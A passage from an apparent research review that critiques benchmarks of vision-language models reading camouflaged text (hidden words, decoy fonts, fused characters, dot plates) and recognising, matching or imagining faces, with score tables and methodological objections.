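The scores before and after training come from test sets of different sizes. Qwen's percentages fit 389 posts before training and 178 after, and LLaVA's fit 194 and 91. Li, Zhou and colleagues may have removed the training posts from the test set, which would be correct. Changing the test set could shift the scores by some points, but it could not explain Qwen's rise from 0.51% to 89.33%.

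Showing the models three solved examples, without any training, barely helped. Qwen2.5-VL-72B went from 0.56 to 0.57% on composed words. Its harm score fell from 11.30 to 2.56%, perhaps because the examples discouraged it from flagging posts it couldn't read. The table lists three models, but this result is based on only one. For LLaVA-1.5-13B and Gemma-3-27B, all six scores with examples match those without to the second decimal place, which is more likely a copying error than a coincidence.

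### Where the fault lies

The retraining shows that the language model doesn't have to change, since the frozen model could output the hidden word once the encoder supplied suitable tokens. The retraining also shows that the encoder's design is capable of the task, as Hemmat and colleagues' retraining of CLIP had shown for silhouettes.

Li, Zhou and colleagues divided the encoder's layers into early, middle and late groups and trained one group at a time to find out which mattered. For composed and darkened words, training the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training the middle or late layers. For object-built words, the choice of layers made little difference. LLaVA showed the same pattern.

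They conclude that the failures stem mainly from the early layers. That is plausible, but retraining the early layers could also compensate for a fault elsewhere, because it changes what every later layer receives. The retrained layers may, for instance, suppress fine texture much as a blur filter does. Filters also help without any training, which suggests that the later layers can already recognise large letters once the competing detail is gone.

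Training the language model while keeping the encoder frozen would be an important comparison, but it is missing. If that also worked, it would show that the original image tokens already contain the word and that the failure comes partly from how the language model uses them. The evidence from Hateful Illusion is mixed. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP groups the pictures by scene, whatever message they hide, and that simple classifiers on the frozen encoder did only 12 to 14 points better than guessing. But Chen and Soydaner reached 79.5% balanced accuracy by training a larger network on the same kind of frozen encoder, using only the original pictures. CLIP's output therefore contains some information about the message, though in a form that is hard to use.

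### Would the repair work on other images?

The training and test pictures in CamHarmTI come from the same process. The composed words were all made with one version of Stable Diffusion (Realistic Vision V5.1) and one ControlNet (QR Code Monster). Generators can leave regular traces, such as a typical way of bending objects to fit a letter, and the retrained encoder may depend on them. This has happened with another trained repair. The network that Liu and colleagues built to redraw hidden shapes did worse than an untrained filter on pictures from a different ControlNet.

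As Li, Zhou and colleagues say, darkened words test the original models on patterns absent from their training, but the retraining included 500 darkened pictures. A stricter test would retrain a model on only composed and object-built words, then measure how many darkened words it can read.

The training and test sets may also share words. Harmful sentences tend to rely on a limited number of key words, and Li, Zhou and colleagues don't report how many different key words they used or whether any appeared only in the test set. An encoder that had learned to recognise only a few dozen common insults and threats would be useful for moderation, but it wouldn't have learned to read hidden text in general.

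Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark at the CVPR conference in June under the title *When Harmful Content Goes Invisible*. Every training picture contained a word, so a model trained this way might start to report words in ordinary beach scenes, and MM-Vet isn't designed to catch such false reports. The most informative check before a platform used an encoder retrained on the benchmark would be to run the model on the same scenes generated without a control image and count how often it reports a word.

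## Overlaid, cut and dotted text: camouflage made without an image generator

Apart from CamHarmTI's darkened words, nearly all the camouflaged pictures described so far came straight from diffusion models. VLMs might therefore be failing on something peculiar to generated scenes, such as the way ControlNet bends objects to fit the target shape. Pictures drawn by a short program rule this out. The experimenter also knows exactly which marks belong to the target, so it is easier to find where reading fails. A model may fail to detect a letter's strokes, or it may detect them but fail to group the ones that belong together.

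### Two phrases in the same space

İncidelen and colleagues used Mixfont's *Decoy Font*, a free font released in July 2026, to make their images of outlined phrases laid over shaded ones. Mixfont argues that AI systems read the outlined phrase because it is drawn more clearly. Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026) describes Mixfont's demonstrations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 read "binge shows" in a picture where people read "sleep early".

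İncidelen and colleagues matched the two phrases in each image in word and letter count. Phrases averaged about 17 characters. The plain prompt only asked the model to transcribe all the text. The guided prompt described both layers and told the model to read the outlines first, then ignore them and focus on the shading as if the picture were blurred. Both prompts came with a rule against guessing.

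The table shows the percentage of phrases transcribed without error. The last two columns are for copies 64 pixels wide, and the others are for images 512 pixels wide.

| Model | Outline, plain prompt | Outline, guided | Shading, plain prompt | Shading, guided | Small shading, plain prompt | Small shading, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
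| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.3 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.7 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 98.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| People | 99.7 | – | 96.3 | – | 98.7 | – |

The models almost always read the outline instead of the shading. Together, the six models read the full-size shading correctly in six of 1,800 attempts with the guided prompt, and never with the plain prompt.

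The zeros came from two different behaviours. Under the guided prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned 1.99 phrases per image, so it nearly always offered a second phrase but never got it fully right. The two Claude models returned 1.02 and 1.03, so they usually left the second phrase out, as the prompt allowed, which does less harm to a user than inventing one.

Some of the wrong phrases contained a few correct letters, which İncidelen and colleagues take as a sign that the models received a weak signal from the shading. The average similarity to the right phrase reached 0.32 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, where 1 means identical. But unrelated English phrases of the same length also share some letters and spaces. Comparing each answer with the shaded phrase from another image would show how much of the 0.32 is due to chance.

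The models can recognize these blurry letterforms, because they read them in the small copies. It is less clear why they fail at full size. İncidelen and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the layers separately, and the most useful control would be to show the shading alone at 512 pixels. If a model could read it, the outlines must be interfering, and the model is failing to separate two sets of strokes. Otherwise, large blurred letters are hard for it even with nothing on top.

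Only two people read each image, and they could squint or view the screen from any distance. They saw each image at both sizes, so reading a phrase in the small copy may have helped them read it in the large one.

GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the six models. In *Decoy Font*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, two users report that it read both "SORRY ROBOT" and "HAPPY HUMAN" in an image made with the font. Those words come from a well-known example, and one of the model's answers named the font, so the model may have known about the trick or looked it up. A chat product may also let a model run code that shrinks the picture. The reports justify testing the larger models on new phrases, but they are not yet evidence that these models can read the shading.

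### Cut characters and overlaid words

In the pictures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made for *Visible Yet Unreadable*, every stroke is sharp, but it is hard to tell which character each stroke belongs to.

The Chinese images were made from 100 four-character idioms by cutting the characters in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally and joining halves from different characters. A fused character might combine the left half of one character with the right half of the next, and a reader who recognises the parts and knows the idiom can work out the rest. The English images were made from 100 eight-letter words by splitting each word in two and printing one half over the other in a different colour. "Hardware" becomes a red "hard" with a green "ware" on top.

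They tested nine models on the idioms with three prompts, ranging from a bare request to an explanation that the picture shows a fused idiom. The table gives each model's best result of the three. The similarity score gives credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Idioms fully correct (%) | Similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
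| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-Next-Vicuna-7B | 0.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%. Ten native speakers scored 100% on everything, according to the results, although the text also calls their accuracy "near-perfect". People evidently found the task easy, but little more can be concluded without scores for each person and item.

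Zhang, Xu and colleagues write that the models read clean text almost perfectly, but they give no scores for the same idioms and words before cutting. This hardly matters for GPT-5. It matters for the two LLaVA models because a similarity of 0.6% suggests that they may barely read Chinese at all, in which case the cuts did not cause their scores of zero.

The scoring rule may also have marked some correct answers wrong. A program removed everything except Chinese characters from the response and then checked for an exact match. Two of the prompts included an instruction to return only the text, but the one that mentioned an idiom didn't. A Chinese reply of "this idiom is" followed by the right four characters would have failed the check. That could explain why Claude Opus 4.1's similarity fell from 15.5% with the bare request to 1.8% with more help.

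Qwen2-VL-7B never got a whole idiom right, but its similarity of 24.4% is roughly what one correct character in four would give. Chinese has thousands of characters in common use, so a model that detected none of the strokes would rarely guess one correctly. Qwen2-VL-7B seems to detect many of the parts but fail to combine them.

Results for the English words varied widely. No model read "hardware", "checksum" or "dendrite", while "keyboard" was read correctly in 55.6% of tests, which fits 10 out of 18 (nine models with two prompts each). Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the strokes collide. Some models may also have read only one half of a word and guessed the other, which is easier with "keyb" than with "hard", since "hard" is already a word. Guessing can't fully explain the difference, though, because "dend" points just as clearly to "dendrite".

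Their broader explanation is that readers know characters consist of parts that combine according to rules, and use this knowledge to repair damaged text. They argue that models rely on general visual regularities and haven't learned this structure. This is plausible, but the experiment measures only whether the final answer is right, and a model that had learned every component of a character could still fail because it couldn't tell which strokes belong to the character.

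A few more questions would distinguish these possibilities. The English test could first show "hard" and "ware" side by side in their two colours, then overlay them and ask for the red letters alone. A model that passes the first test and fails the second can't separate overlapping strokes. If it reads both halves from the overlay but still doesn't answer "hardware", it has trouble combining them. For Chinese, describing the halves in words and asking for the idiom would test the structural knowledge without a picture. The English prompt also needs correcting, because it describes the halves as "diagonally fused" when one lies over the other.

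### Numbers made of dots

An Ishihara plate, used to diagnose colour blindness, is a disc of coloured dots in which some dots form a number. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to make such plates for the numbers 0 to 99. The program fills a disc with randomly placed dots that don't overlap, then colours each dot according to whether it falls on the number, using a black number on a white background as a guide. Each number appears in five sets of colours taken from the original test, for a total of 500 plates.

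They also made a second version of every plate that shows only the number's dots. This version serves as a control because a model has to join the dots into digits in both versions but has to separate them from other dots only in the full plate. The other two experiments lack this kind of control.

The models answered an open question about which number they saw, and yes-or-no questions that named either the right number or a wrong one. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

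| Model | Full plate, open question | Number's dots only, open question | Full plate, accepts right number | Full plate, rejects wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.4 | 96.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.8 | 12.4 | 0.8 | 99.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 80.8 | 67.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 9.8 | 95.8 | 6.0 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.6 | 97.2 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
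| Qwen2-VL-72B | 3.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 3.0 | 31.4 | 57.6 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.2 | 51.0 | 10.8 | 92.8 |

Six of the nine models read at least 80% of the numbers when only the relevant dots were present, so they can join separate dots into a digit. They fail when they have to pick those dots out by colour. Claude 3 Haiku and the two Llama models had trouble even without the background dots, so their scores on full plates are weaker evidence about camouflage.

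Twenty people without colour blindness read 97% of the numbers without a background and 89% of the full plates. They saw only ten images of each kind. The best model read three of the same ten full plates correctly.

The models did best on the first set of colours and worst on the third. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between number and background. If so, it must be contrast in hue, because the two are similar in average brightness. By a standard formula, the first set's grey-green background has a brightness of 118 on a scale from 0 to 255, and its two oranges have 127 and 137. In the third set, the number's colours average 146 and the background's 147, though individual dots range from 91 to 198. The third set also uses ten colours instead of three, so a model has to treat quite different shades as parts of one digit. Turning the pictures grey, as Rostamkhani and colleagues'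 filter did, would probably erase the numbers in them completely.

Models may struggle to keep track of which colour is where, even without camouflage. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), models had to copy out plain grids of squares in three colours. GPT-5-mini got 99.9% of the squares right in a 6-by-6 grid but only 33.7% in a 20-by-20 grid, about what guessing would give. Gemini 3 Flash got 87.8% on the larger grid. A model that loses track of colours in a regular grid has little chance of tracking them across several hundred irregular dots.

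### Agreement and invention

The form of a yes-or-no question can easily make scores misleading. Qwen2-VL-72B accepted the right number on 96.6% of full plates, but it also accepted a wrong number on 92.4% of them. On plates without a background, it accepted 98% of right numbers and rejected 96% of wrong ones, so it said yes by default only when it couldn't make out the number. After Ling and colleagues showed it one example of each answer, it said no to almost everything, and its acceptance of right numbers on full plates fell from 96.6% to 0.4%.

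Qwen2-VL-2B had the opposite bias. It correctly named 95.8% of the numbers shown without a background, but when asked whether the right number was there, it answered yes only 2% of the time, so its yes-or-no score is almost useless as a measure of its vision.

Ling and colleagues describe invented numbers as a widespread problem, but they don't report how often the models declined to answer. The open prompt asked only for the number, and every plate contained one. Measuring how often models report a number that isn't there would require plates coloured entirely in the background colours.

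*Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), which hides a number in a moving display, shows more clearly the difference between inventing an answer and giving up. Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently gave wrong numbers in all ten runs, which would mislead a user. GPT-5-Thinking wrote code to average and mask the images, often for several minutes, then stopped without an answer.

### The Turing Eye Test and the question of what to train

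In the CamHarmTI study, Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained only the visual encoder. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also trained the language model by itself. Their Turing Eye Test has four parts:

- HiddenText (150 images) builds letters from pieces of pictures, which look like a detailed scene when magnified.
- ColorBlind (150 images) consists of dot plates with extra dots that share some of the target's colour.
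- ChineseLigatures (40 images) merges several Chinese characters into one.
- 3DCaptcha (150 images) shows characters on twisted, curved surfaces.

None of the fifteen models Gao and colleagues tested read a single HiddenText image at the first attempt. Even with 32 attempts per image, only one model succeeded, on one image out of 150. When asked for the hidden word in a picture of a castle, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "castle". They report no human scores, so we can't tell from this test how far the models fall short of people.

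They then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, using 1,076 images from a real moderation system. Most are profile pictures that hide web addresses, contact details or slogans. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a similarity score out of 100.

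| Part trained | HiddenText | ColorBlind | Moderation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 |
| Language model only | 0.0 | 0.7 | 29.3 |
| Visual encoder only | 86.7 | 87.3 | 71.1 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 77.3 | 88.6 |

Training only the language model achieved almost nothing in either study, so the original image tokens probably don't contain the hidden letters in an easily usable form.

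Gao and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion, that models need to reason within the image itself instead of turning it into tokens first. They bound the error of an answer by

$$\|\hat{y}-y\| \le L\,(\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $y$ the right one and $L$ a constant. $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ measures what the encoder's output lacks for the task, and $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ what the projector loses when it converts that output for the language model. An upper bound doesn't prove that errors must occur, so they add the assumption that the projector maps pictures with the same content but different layouts to nearly the same tokens. Their own training result counts against this. With the projector and language model unchanged, the retrained encoder brought HiddenText from 0 to 86.7%, so the projector was able to pass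 the letters on.

Their better argument is that the gains didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style. Peng and colleagues had more success training the whole model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that also received a shrunken view of the image and the correct text. Given only the original image, the trained model scored 44.6% on HC-Bench, up from 1.8% before training. Its scores on ordinary documents fell slightly.

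### Looking for the letters inside the encoder

Peng and colleagues also tested directly whether the encoder registers hidden letters. For this they returned to ControlNet images, where they knew exactly which tokens covered each letter. They trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen3.5-9B's unchanged encoder and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.956 to 0.981 at detecting whether a picture contained hidden text, but much lower at identifying which of ten characters it was, with 0.718 for Chinese characters and 0.612 for Latin letters.

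The classifier scored 0.774 when it used only the tokens lying on the strokes, 0.684 with the same number of tokens taken at random from the area of the text, and 0.649 with a selection of the same shape shifted to the wrong place. So the encoder captures some information about the letters, and part of the difficulty is finding the tokens that belong together. But even with the right tokens, the classifier didn't always identify the letter, so poor grouping can't be the only problem.

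In another control, they kept the number of image tokens at 64 and removed fine detail from the moderation images, which raised the similarity score from 29.2 to 67.0. Blurring therefore helps even when the number of tokens stays the same, which may partly explain why shrinking helps. Gao and colleagues had found that shrinking HiddenText pictures and enlarging them again made results worse, so the benefit may depend on the type of picture and on how much detail the blur removes.

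Newer models still score far below people on the moderation images. People scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. These scores also count plainly visible text, which some of the images contain. Peng and colleagues also tested the three models on HC-Bench, where the reported percentages are consistent with a set of 56 images, presumably the half with hidden text. With each image reduced to an eighth of its width and height, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 33.9% right, Claude Opus 5 19.6% and GPT-6 Astra 12.5%. Earlier re-runs of HC-Bench didn't include large models, and these results make the benchmark's original scores of 91 to 100% for shrunken images look even harder to reproduce.

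## Naming celebrities and seeing faces in objects

HC-Bench accepted "face" as the answer for a hidden portrait, and *The Perceptual Observatory* asked models only to match and locate celebrity faces. Neither shows whether a model can tell who is in a camouflaged picture. A test of this would first need to establish what the model can do with an ordinary, clear picture of a face.

A picture of a face can test four abilities: detecting that there is a face at all, locating it, matching it to another picture of the same person, and naming the person. A model can match two pictures without knowing who the person is. To name the person, it must have learned the name, and its developer must allow it to give it.

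*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions about faces and found that a model can be much better at matching faces than at naming celebrities, or the reverse. GPT-4o correctly answered 78.0% of the questions on matching clear faces but only 28.0% of those on naming celebrities, about what guessing would give. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 54.3% on naming and 23.8% on matching. Its developers designed it for single images, which may explain the low matching score.

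A naming test on disguised faces should therefore count only the people whom the model can name in a clear picture:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{people named in both the clear and the disguised picture}}{\text{people named in the clear picture}}$$

If a model can name 10 of 50 celebrities in clear photographs and 4 of those 10 in disguise, it scores 8% on the disguised pictures overall, but that score mostly reflects which celebrities it can name in clear photographs. Its retention, the share of those 10 it can still name in disguise, is 40%.

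In FaceXBench, human participants averaged 65.5% across the three recognition tasks, below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 70.0%. One of these tasks is naming celebrities, and few people know all of them.

### Matching clear faces, and faces seen in infrared

Even with clear photographs, VLMs match faces much less reliably than specialised software. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested open models on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. On a standard set of web photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B scored highest of the open models with 93.3%, against 99.8% for a specialised face-recognition network. When the two photographs were taken up to 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 66.0% and the specialised network 98.3%.

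LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 50.00% on all six sets of photographs. It almost certainly gave the same answer for every pair, so a test with camouflaged faces could not measure its visual ability.

Matching gets harder when the pictures come from different kinds of camera. A thermal image keeps the rough layout of a face but shows heat instead of its familiar light and dark areas. This resembles a stylised illusion, except that nothing hides the face. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that an ordinary photograph and an infrared or thermal one showed the same person. The table gives the equal error rate as a percentage. This is the error rate at the cut-off where a model wrongly accepts pairs of different people at the same rate as it wrongly rejects pairs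 of the same person. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

| Model | Near-infrared | Short-wave infrared | Thermal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9 | 12.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8 | 21.0 | 38.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 7.9 | 25.2 | 43.2 |
| EdgeFace | 0.0 | 0.7 | 22.5 |
| xEdgeFace | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |

EdgeFace, a small specialised network trained on ordinary colour photographs, also does badly on thermal images. xEdgeFace has the same design but was also trained on image pairs from different cameras, which cuts the error rate to 5.8%. The thermal images must therefore contain enough information to identify most of these people, but the models fail to use it. As with camouflaged words, training helped much more than examples in the prompt. Showing Qwen3-VL-8B one matching and one non-matching pair beforehand left its thermal error rate at 28.8% and raised its other two error rates.

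The VLMs would do worse in a security check than their equal error rates suggest. At a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs showing different people, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 4.0% of the true thermal matches, while xEdgeFace accepted 82.0%.

Shrinking an image helps models read hidden words but may work poorly for faces. In FaceXBench, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 76.3% on high-resolution faces and 42.0% on low-resolution ones, and GPT-4o fell from 78.0% to 49.0%. There were only 100 low-resolution questions, and they may differ from the others in ways besides resolution. Still, the drop is consistent with low resolution removing the small differences between faces.

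### Does a model match faces by naming them?

A model that recognises a celebrity in two photographs can match them by naming each face and checking whether the names agree, without comparing facial features. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that VLMs rely on this shortcut for objects of all kinds and do much worse when an object has no name.

The face test used celebrities as the known people and faces from an AI-generated collection as the unknown ones. The image generator Nano Banana 2 used one picture of each person to make four new close-ups with different poses, lighting, clothes and hairstyles. Everyone was an East Asian man, so a model couldn't find the answer from gender or ethnicity alone. A celebrity counted as known to a model if it named him correctly in at least one of the four pictures, which left 8 to 11 celebrities per model.

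In each question, the model saw a marked face in one image and had to choose the same person from four faces in a second image. Shahgir and colleagues also bypassed the model's answer and compared its internal representations directly. They took the tokens covering the marked face at a given layer of the language model, measured how similar they were to the tokens covering each candidate, and chose the most similar candidate. The similarity measure, MaxSim, looks for the best partner for each token:

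$$\text{MaxSim}(R,K)=\sum_{i\in R}\max_{j\in K}\;\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)$$

$R$ is the set of tokens for the marked face, $K$ is the set for one candidate, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at that layer. This probe requires no training and doesn't use written answers from the model. The table compares the percentage it gets correct with the percentage the model gets correct when answering directly. Guessing gives 25%.

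| Model | Known faces, answer | Known faces, probe | Unknown faces, answer | Unknown faces, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.1 | 97.2 | 41.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 84.2 | 93.2 | 56.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.9 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.8 | 61.2 | 32.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 42.1 |

All five models matched known faces better than unknown ones. The probe always did better than the models' own answers, by as much as 30 points for Qwen3-VL-2B on unknown faces. So the smaller Qwen models in particular encode information about a face that their answers don't reflect. The probe's scores are somewhat inflated, because Shahgir and colleagues report results from its best layer.

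They conclude that the models struggle with unknown faces mainly because the models lack names for them, not because visual information is missing. The face results only partly support this, because the probe also did much worse on unknown faces. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between known and unknown faces is 18.2 points in the answers and 18.7 in the probe. The internal representations of the unknown faces were evidently already harder to tell apart, at least by this simple measure.

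The argument is stronger for shapes. Shahgir and colleagues ran the same test with common shapes, such as stars and circles, and with random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 93.5% on common shapes to 48.4% on squiggles, while the probe's fell only from 100% to 91.7%. The model had nearly all the information it needed to match the squiggles but still got about half of them wrong.

The pictures may also bias the face comparison. The image generator may have learned the celebrities' faces and so kept their likeness more consistent across the four close-ups. And a celebrity counted as known only if a model had recognised him in one of these pictures, while the unknown faces went through no such selection. Comparing how well different models match the same pictures of the same man could avoid both problems, because the published lists show that the models recognise different celebrities.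 Gemma-3-4B recognised Bruce Lee and Jack Ma, for example, but Gemma-3-12B didn't.

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether names emerge inside a model. This technique converts a token's representation partway through the language model into a word, as if the model had to answer at that point. For a picture of the singer Jungkook, Gemma-3-12B's early layers gave unrelated words such as "and". The word became "Jungkook" at about layer 34, and later "BTS", his band.

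Two training experiments show that a model can extend the shortcut to new shapes and can also learn to work without it. Teaching Qwen3-VL-2B made-up names for ten squiggles raised its accuracy at matching them from 29.0% to between 62.8% and 86.0%, depending on the kind of name. Training it directly to match squiggles gave 98.7% accuracy on squiggles it had never seen and so can't have learned names for. This training included no faces, but it also raised the model's accuracy at matching unknown faces from 41.1% to 60.4%.

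Camouflage makes facial features harder to compare. If models do match celebrities by name, it may also prevent them from recovering the name, so their accuracy should drop more for celebrities than for unknown people. The Perceptual Observatory can't test this prediction because all its faces were of celebrities.

### A model that couldn't name the celebrities

Shahgir and colleagues left the InternVL3.5 models out of the face test because these models recognised so few celebrities. They showed the 14B version four clear pictures of each of 21 famous people and asked it to name them. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time and Cristiano Ronaldo once. It never correctly named any of the others, who included Lionel Messi, Jackie Chan and Yao Ming.

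In total, the model named the person correctly in 9 of 84 attempts and incorrectly in 65. In the other 10, it responded that it couldn't identify the person. The prompt called for only a single sentence naming the person, which probably encouraged guessing.

Poor likenesses are unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, although the image generator made most or all of the pictures and could have introduced some. At least one of the Qwen or Gemma models recognised each of the 14 celebrities in the main face set, while InternVL3.5-14B recognised none of them.

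The Perceptual Observatory also tested InternVL3.5-14B, which nearly always picked out the right celebrity face in clean images, a task it could do without knowing the names. But the model would score close to zero on a benchmark that required naming celebrities hidden in landscapes, and someone who hadn't checked whether it could name clear faces would attribute the low score to the camouflage.

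### Refusing to name someone

Some models don't name people even when they recognise them. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Vision* states that Claude can't be used to name people in images and refuses to do so. Amazon's *Image understanding limitations* describes the same restriction for its Nova models.

Such a refusal can look like poor vision in FaceXBench, which counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't select any of the four options. Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o often declined to answer questions about people's age, gender or race, and they attribute this to its safety training. They don't say how often it declined to name a celebrity, but refusals could also explain its 28.0% score on that task. For instance, it would score 28% if it refused 60% of the questions and got 70% of the others right. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model with a similar matching score, named 68.7%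 of the celebrities.

The responses of InternVL3.5-14B raise the same question on a smaller scale. When it responded that it couldn't identify Jack Ma, it may have been unable to recognize him, or it may have been trained to decline. It didn't refuse to name people in general, since it gave 65 wrong names.

A benchmark could avoid much of this problem by asking models to match faces instead of naming them, or by hiding cartoon characters, who have no privacy to protect. If it asks for the names of real people, it should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A wrong name is also worse for a user than a refusal, especially if the picture shows someone doing something embarrassing or illegal.

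### Faces in objects

So far, every test of whether models can find camouflaged faces has used only images that contain one. These tests can measure how often a model misses a face, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. A model that reported a face in every image would have a perfect detection rate, so a high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

Objects that look like faces are a good test of this. People readily see a face in an electrical outlet or a coffee stain, an effect called pareidolia, but they know nobody is there. For *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected about 5,000 such pictures from the web, marked the illusory faces and recorded what kind of face each resembled.

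Face-detection software mostly missed these faces. Hamilton and colleagues tested two versions of a detector called RetinaFace and measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the marked faces with fewer false alarms. The smaller version scored 7.9% and the larger 2.8%. Extra training on animal faces raised the scores to 16.7% and 15.4%, while training on illusory faces raised them to 33.9% and 27.1%. They write that training on animal faces closes about half the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. In their results, it closed about half the gap for the larger version but only about a third for the smaller one.

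Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used this collection to test three VLMs, two versions of CLIP and an image classifier that takes no text. Each model had to assign a cropped picture to one of five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The main comparison used 400 illusory faces that the annotators had not read as human. Each came with three controls from the same photograph:

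- a piece of the background that contained no marked face;
- the illusory face cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and textures but breaks up the arrangement;
- a plain patch in the average colour of the illusory face.

If a model says "human" because it has noticed two eyes above a mouth, it should say so less often for the controls. Chen and colleagues measure this by subtraction:

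$$\Delta_c = p_{\text{face}} - p_c$$

where $p_{\text{face}}$ is the share of illusory faces that the model calls human and $p_c$ the share for a control $c$. The table shows these shares in per cent, for a prompt that described the first four categories as kinds of face. The last column gives the results for photographs of real people.

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour | Real face |
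|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | – |
| ViT-B/16, no text | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | – |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labeled similar shares of the illusory faces as human, but for different reasons. LLaVA-1.5 responded to the arrangement of the features, since it gave this label far less often when they were shuffled or absent. Qwen2-VL labeled every plain patch as human, so its perfect score on real faces is not evidence that it can detect a face, at least with this prompt.

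When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person every time, such as one standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same kind of description when they sent no image. This is a serious fault for any system that has to report whether someone is present, and a test containing only pictures of people would not reveal it.

SmolVLM came closest to separating real faces from illusory ones. It has about as many parameters as Qwen2-VL-2B, so small size alone doesn't explain Qwen2-VL's behaviour.

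### How the wording changes what a model reports

The results depended heavily on how the prompt described the categories. LLaVA-1.5 labeled 11.0% of the illusory faces human when the prompt gave only the category names, and 59.0% when the prompt described the categories as kinds of face. A third prompt mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With that prompt, the model labeled 96.2% of the illusory faces human, but it also labeled every plain patch human. The hints in many prompts for camouflaged images may increase false reports in the same way.

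For CLIP, the description of the "other" category made the biggest difference. CLIP picks whichever text fits the picture best, and "none of the above" describes nothing that a picture could resemble. Chen and colleagues tried using several texts for each category and describing "other" as things like textures and household objects without a face. With these changes, CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 22.0% of the shuffled pictures as human, down from 86.0%.

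Blurring had a similar effect to shuffling. With the original category texts, both CLIP models classified about 84% of heavily blurred illusory faces as human, a much higher share than for the sharp ones. With the more concrete texts, the two models' rates were 0% and 13.5%. Blurring is also one of the main fixes for camouflaged images, so anyone who uses it to look for hidden faces should check how many faces a model detects in blurred scenes that contain none.

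### How people compare

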